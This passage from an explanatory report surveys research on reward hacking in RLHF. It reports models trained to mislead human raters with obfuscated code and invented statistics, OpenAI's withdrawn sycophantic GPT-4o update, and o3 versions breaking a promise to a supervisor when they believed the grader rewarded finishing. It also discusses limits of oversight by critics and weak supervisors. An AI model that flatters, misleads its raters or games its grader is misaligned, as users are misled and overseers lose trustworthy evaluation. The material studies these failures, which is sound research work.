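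The experiments with faulty automatic checkers had a similar pattern. Training still worked when many rewards were randomly reversed, but it failed when the checker made an error that the model could learn to trigger.

### Raters who became easier to fool

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn through training to exploit errors that real people miss. They had people judge answers that two small language models gave before and after training. In a reading task, 35 people saw which of two answers to a question about a long passage the model chose, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

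| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers. The models' accuracy barely changed under any of these rewards. In the first row, the error rate of people's judgements rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The two right-hand columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

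The programming task shows how training can produce errors that raters miss. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, which left people relying on their tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the fault easy to find. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

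People spent slightly longer on the model's programs after training than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. This is good evidence that faults in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, though, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The reward for programming came from a program that imitated raters. But the people who gave the ratings behind the first row had no time limit, so haste among the original raters can't be the whole explanation.

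### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

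OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

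The ratings also helped the update pass testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. If users rate flattery highly, a model that flatters them will do well both in training on their ratings and in a trial that measures those ratings.

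In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes later experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot or read its advice. Sycophantic answers made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, but they preferred the models that gave such answers. A user who gives the advice a thumbs-up right after reading it doesn't yet know how it will affect the relationship.

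### How far human preferences explain sycophancy

The GPT-4o episode suggests that raters generally like agreement, but the evidence is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers, using a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

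| Collection | Overall gap, in points | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from paid raters | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, from users of the site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, from raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters are sometimes right to prefer agreement, because a user who makes a correct claim deserves it. Many of the positive gaps occurred when the user was correct. The clearest warning sign is the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where people often favoured the more agreeable answer to a user who was wrong. But the corresponding gap in Community Alignment was slightly negative, so the result depends on who rates the answers and what they think their task is.

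Training can amplify even a small preference. Under the formula for the best model with a drift penalty of weight *β*, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e^(0.1/*β*). When *β* is 0.1, that is a factor of about 2.7.

Ratings can't be the only cause, because models often become sycophantic before they learn from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, each model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

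One of the larger increases came after training on preferences, in a final stage that used automatically checked rewards. OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time before that stage and 93.5% after it. These results weaken the idea that raters are mainly to blame, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Raters could still have contributed, since some of the demonstrations may have come from models that had learned from ratings.

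### How 2026 models measure on sycophancy

Newer models do better on some tests but remain easy to sway. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat, using both a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often when the question was leading, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often.

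This resistance disappeared when the user expressed the same preference differently. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh warns that if developers train models against a particular phrasing, a test that uses that phrasing will make the problem look fixed. Neither cat name is correct, so the experiment measures how easily a user can influence a model, not how often the model endorses a falsehood.

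Other results also differ on whether newer models are less sycophantic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, though updated models still had substantial problems. Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) describes a Stanford study that retested 50 known weaknesses on 20 models. Nearly half had practically disappeared from newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger.

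Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). An automatic classifier made these judgements, so some may be wrong.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model could learn one trick that fools its raters, or it could learn to do whatever it predicts will earn a reward. The second habit would be harder to detect, because the model would behave well whenever its raters reward good behaviour.

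In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their grader by changing what the models believed about it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and memos claiming, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write different code.

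Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the models' choices changed much less between versions. So the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a further experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

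| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so the notable change is the fall to 9%. It became much more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, even though it also believed its developers wanted the task finished. This gives some reason to expect accurate feedback to work, but only while the model believes it is being graded.

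The experiment is convincing about these versions because they differed only in what they had learned about the two parties. It doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, and the trend was weaker in two of the four main coding tests. The grader in the documents was also a program, not a person. Still, the result suggests how a rater's mistakes could spread. A model that had learned what its grader tends to miss could use that knowledge on a new task, even if it had never been rewarded for that particular error.

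### Replacing or assisting the rater

A language model used as a judge in place of mistaken raters can have systematic faults too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into criteria for grading answers. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised a chosen value and another on criteria that played it down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause this, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

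Another approach keeps the human rater and adds a critic, a model that points out possible errors. In the example with two writing styles, the persuasive style no longer earns higher ratings once raters miss fewer than 20% of its errors. A critic would therefore need to expose just over a third of the errors that raters now miss.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a critic for code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, and it found more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. These results suggest that critics are useful, but they don't show what happens when a model trains for a long time against a rater and critic together. Training might then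 favour errors that fool both. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on helping raters had not tested that help on subtle, misleading errors.

Raters can also score each step of an answer instead of the whole. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. They used these to train a reward model, which chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. It chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

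When raters score each step, a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is less likely to score well. But the experiment used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it didn't test whether that model would learn to write convincing but faulty steps. The method also works best where a rater can check each step on its own. A rater who has three minutes to check a long passage may still be unable to confirm that a quotation is real.

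The hardest case is a model that knows more than anyone who could rate it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human rater. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two it closed. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has closed half of it.

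When GPT-4 learned language tasks from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. Adding a reward for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. So a learner can do better than its teacher, probably because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining and needs the labels mainly to identify the task. But simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task most relevant to RLHF.

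Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a weak model's mistakes. A strong model has been trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting people's mistakes, so it could fit the ratings best by learning the raters' errors along with their good judgements.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and other researchers had models label examples themselves, choosing labels that fitted together well. On three tasks, training on these labels worked about as well as training on ground truth and better than using labels from crowd workers. Like methods that use other intrinsic signals, though, this one depends on the model already having a good idea of what is right.

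In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gains more from a weak supervisor when the two know different things. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, a model checking another will miss more errors because it makes the same ones, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't average those errors out.
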